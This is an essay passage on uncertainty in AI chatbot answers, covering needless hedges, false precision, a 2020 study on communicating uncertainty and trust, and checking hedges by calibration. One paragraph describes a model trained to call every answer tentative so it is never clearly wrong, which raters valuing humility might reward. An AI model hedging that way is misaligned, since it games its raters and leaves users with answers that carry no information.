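Hedging every claim clutters an answer. A biography that began every clause with "it appears that" would be hard to read, and readers would stop noticing the phrase. OpenAI's rule of thumb is to mention uncertainty when doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. Readers don't need a caveat about whether the mutton was well done, but a pupil writing about Napoleon's state of mind would need to know that Napoleon's confidence is an inference.

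Many hedges only excuse a detail that the writer had no reason to include, so cutting the detail also removes the hedge. "Perhaps glancing uneasily at the rain, Napoleon shrugged" becomes shorter and more accurate without the first six words. OpenAI gives a similar example of false precision. Asked how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age, a model should write "over 100" or give a range, because "127" implies a count that the model can't support.

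Companies may also worry that readers will trust a hesitant chatbot less and switch to a more confident one. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) studied a similar worry about news and official statistics in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers*. Across experiments with 5,780 people, including one experiment run on the BBC News website, readers noticed the uncertainty but trusted the numbers and their source only slightly less. Most of the loss of trust came from verbal statements of uncertainty, and numerical ranges did little harm. But people may be less patient with a chatbot than with a statistics office, and none of the participants could switch to a rival that sounded sure.

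Another objection, that people ignore hedges, is only partly right. In the medical experiment, hedges had some effect but left some misplaced trust. The case of the mourner whose simulated grandmother "might have" shaken her head slightly is harder, because the hedge did nothing and a stronger one might not have helped. The program could have left the gesture out, or asked the woman whether her grandmother had a characteristic gesture.

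The most serious objection is that hedges can keep a model from ever being clearly wrong. A company can train a model to call every topic complex and every answer tentative. Its answers would look humble but tell users nothing, and a rater who valued humility might reward them. OpenAI's rejected reply about Acme has this fault, and so does a chatbot's claim that nobody can know another person's mind when the answer is in Anne Frank's diary.

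For checkable claims, outsiders can test a model's hedges by counting how often its hedged and unhedged statements prove right. If statements introduced with "I think" are right as often as those without it, the phrase carries no information about how reliable a statement is.

Nobody can count how often claims about unrecorded feelings are right, so a reader has to look at what supports each sentence. A hedged claim about a feeling can't be refuted if no witness, letter or action supports it. But "He ordered supper for that evening, so he probably expected to win" could turn out to be mistaken, for example if somebody found a note in which he told the cook to keep up appearances.
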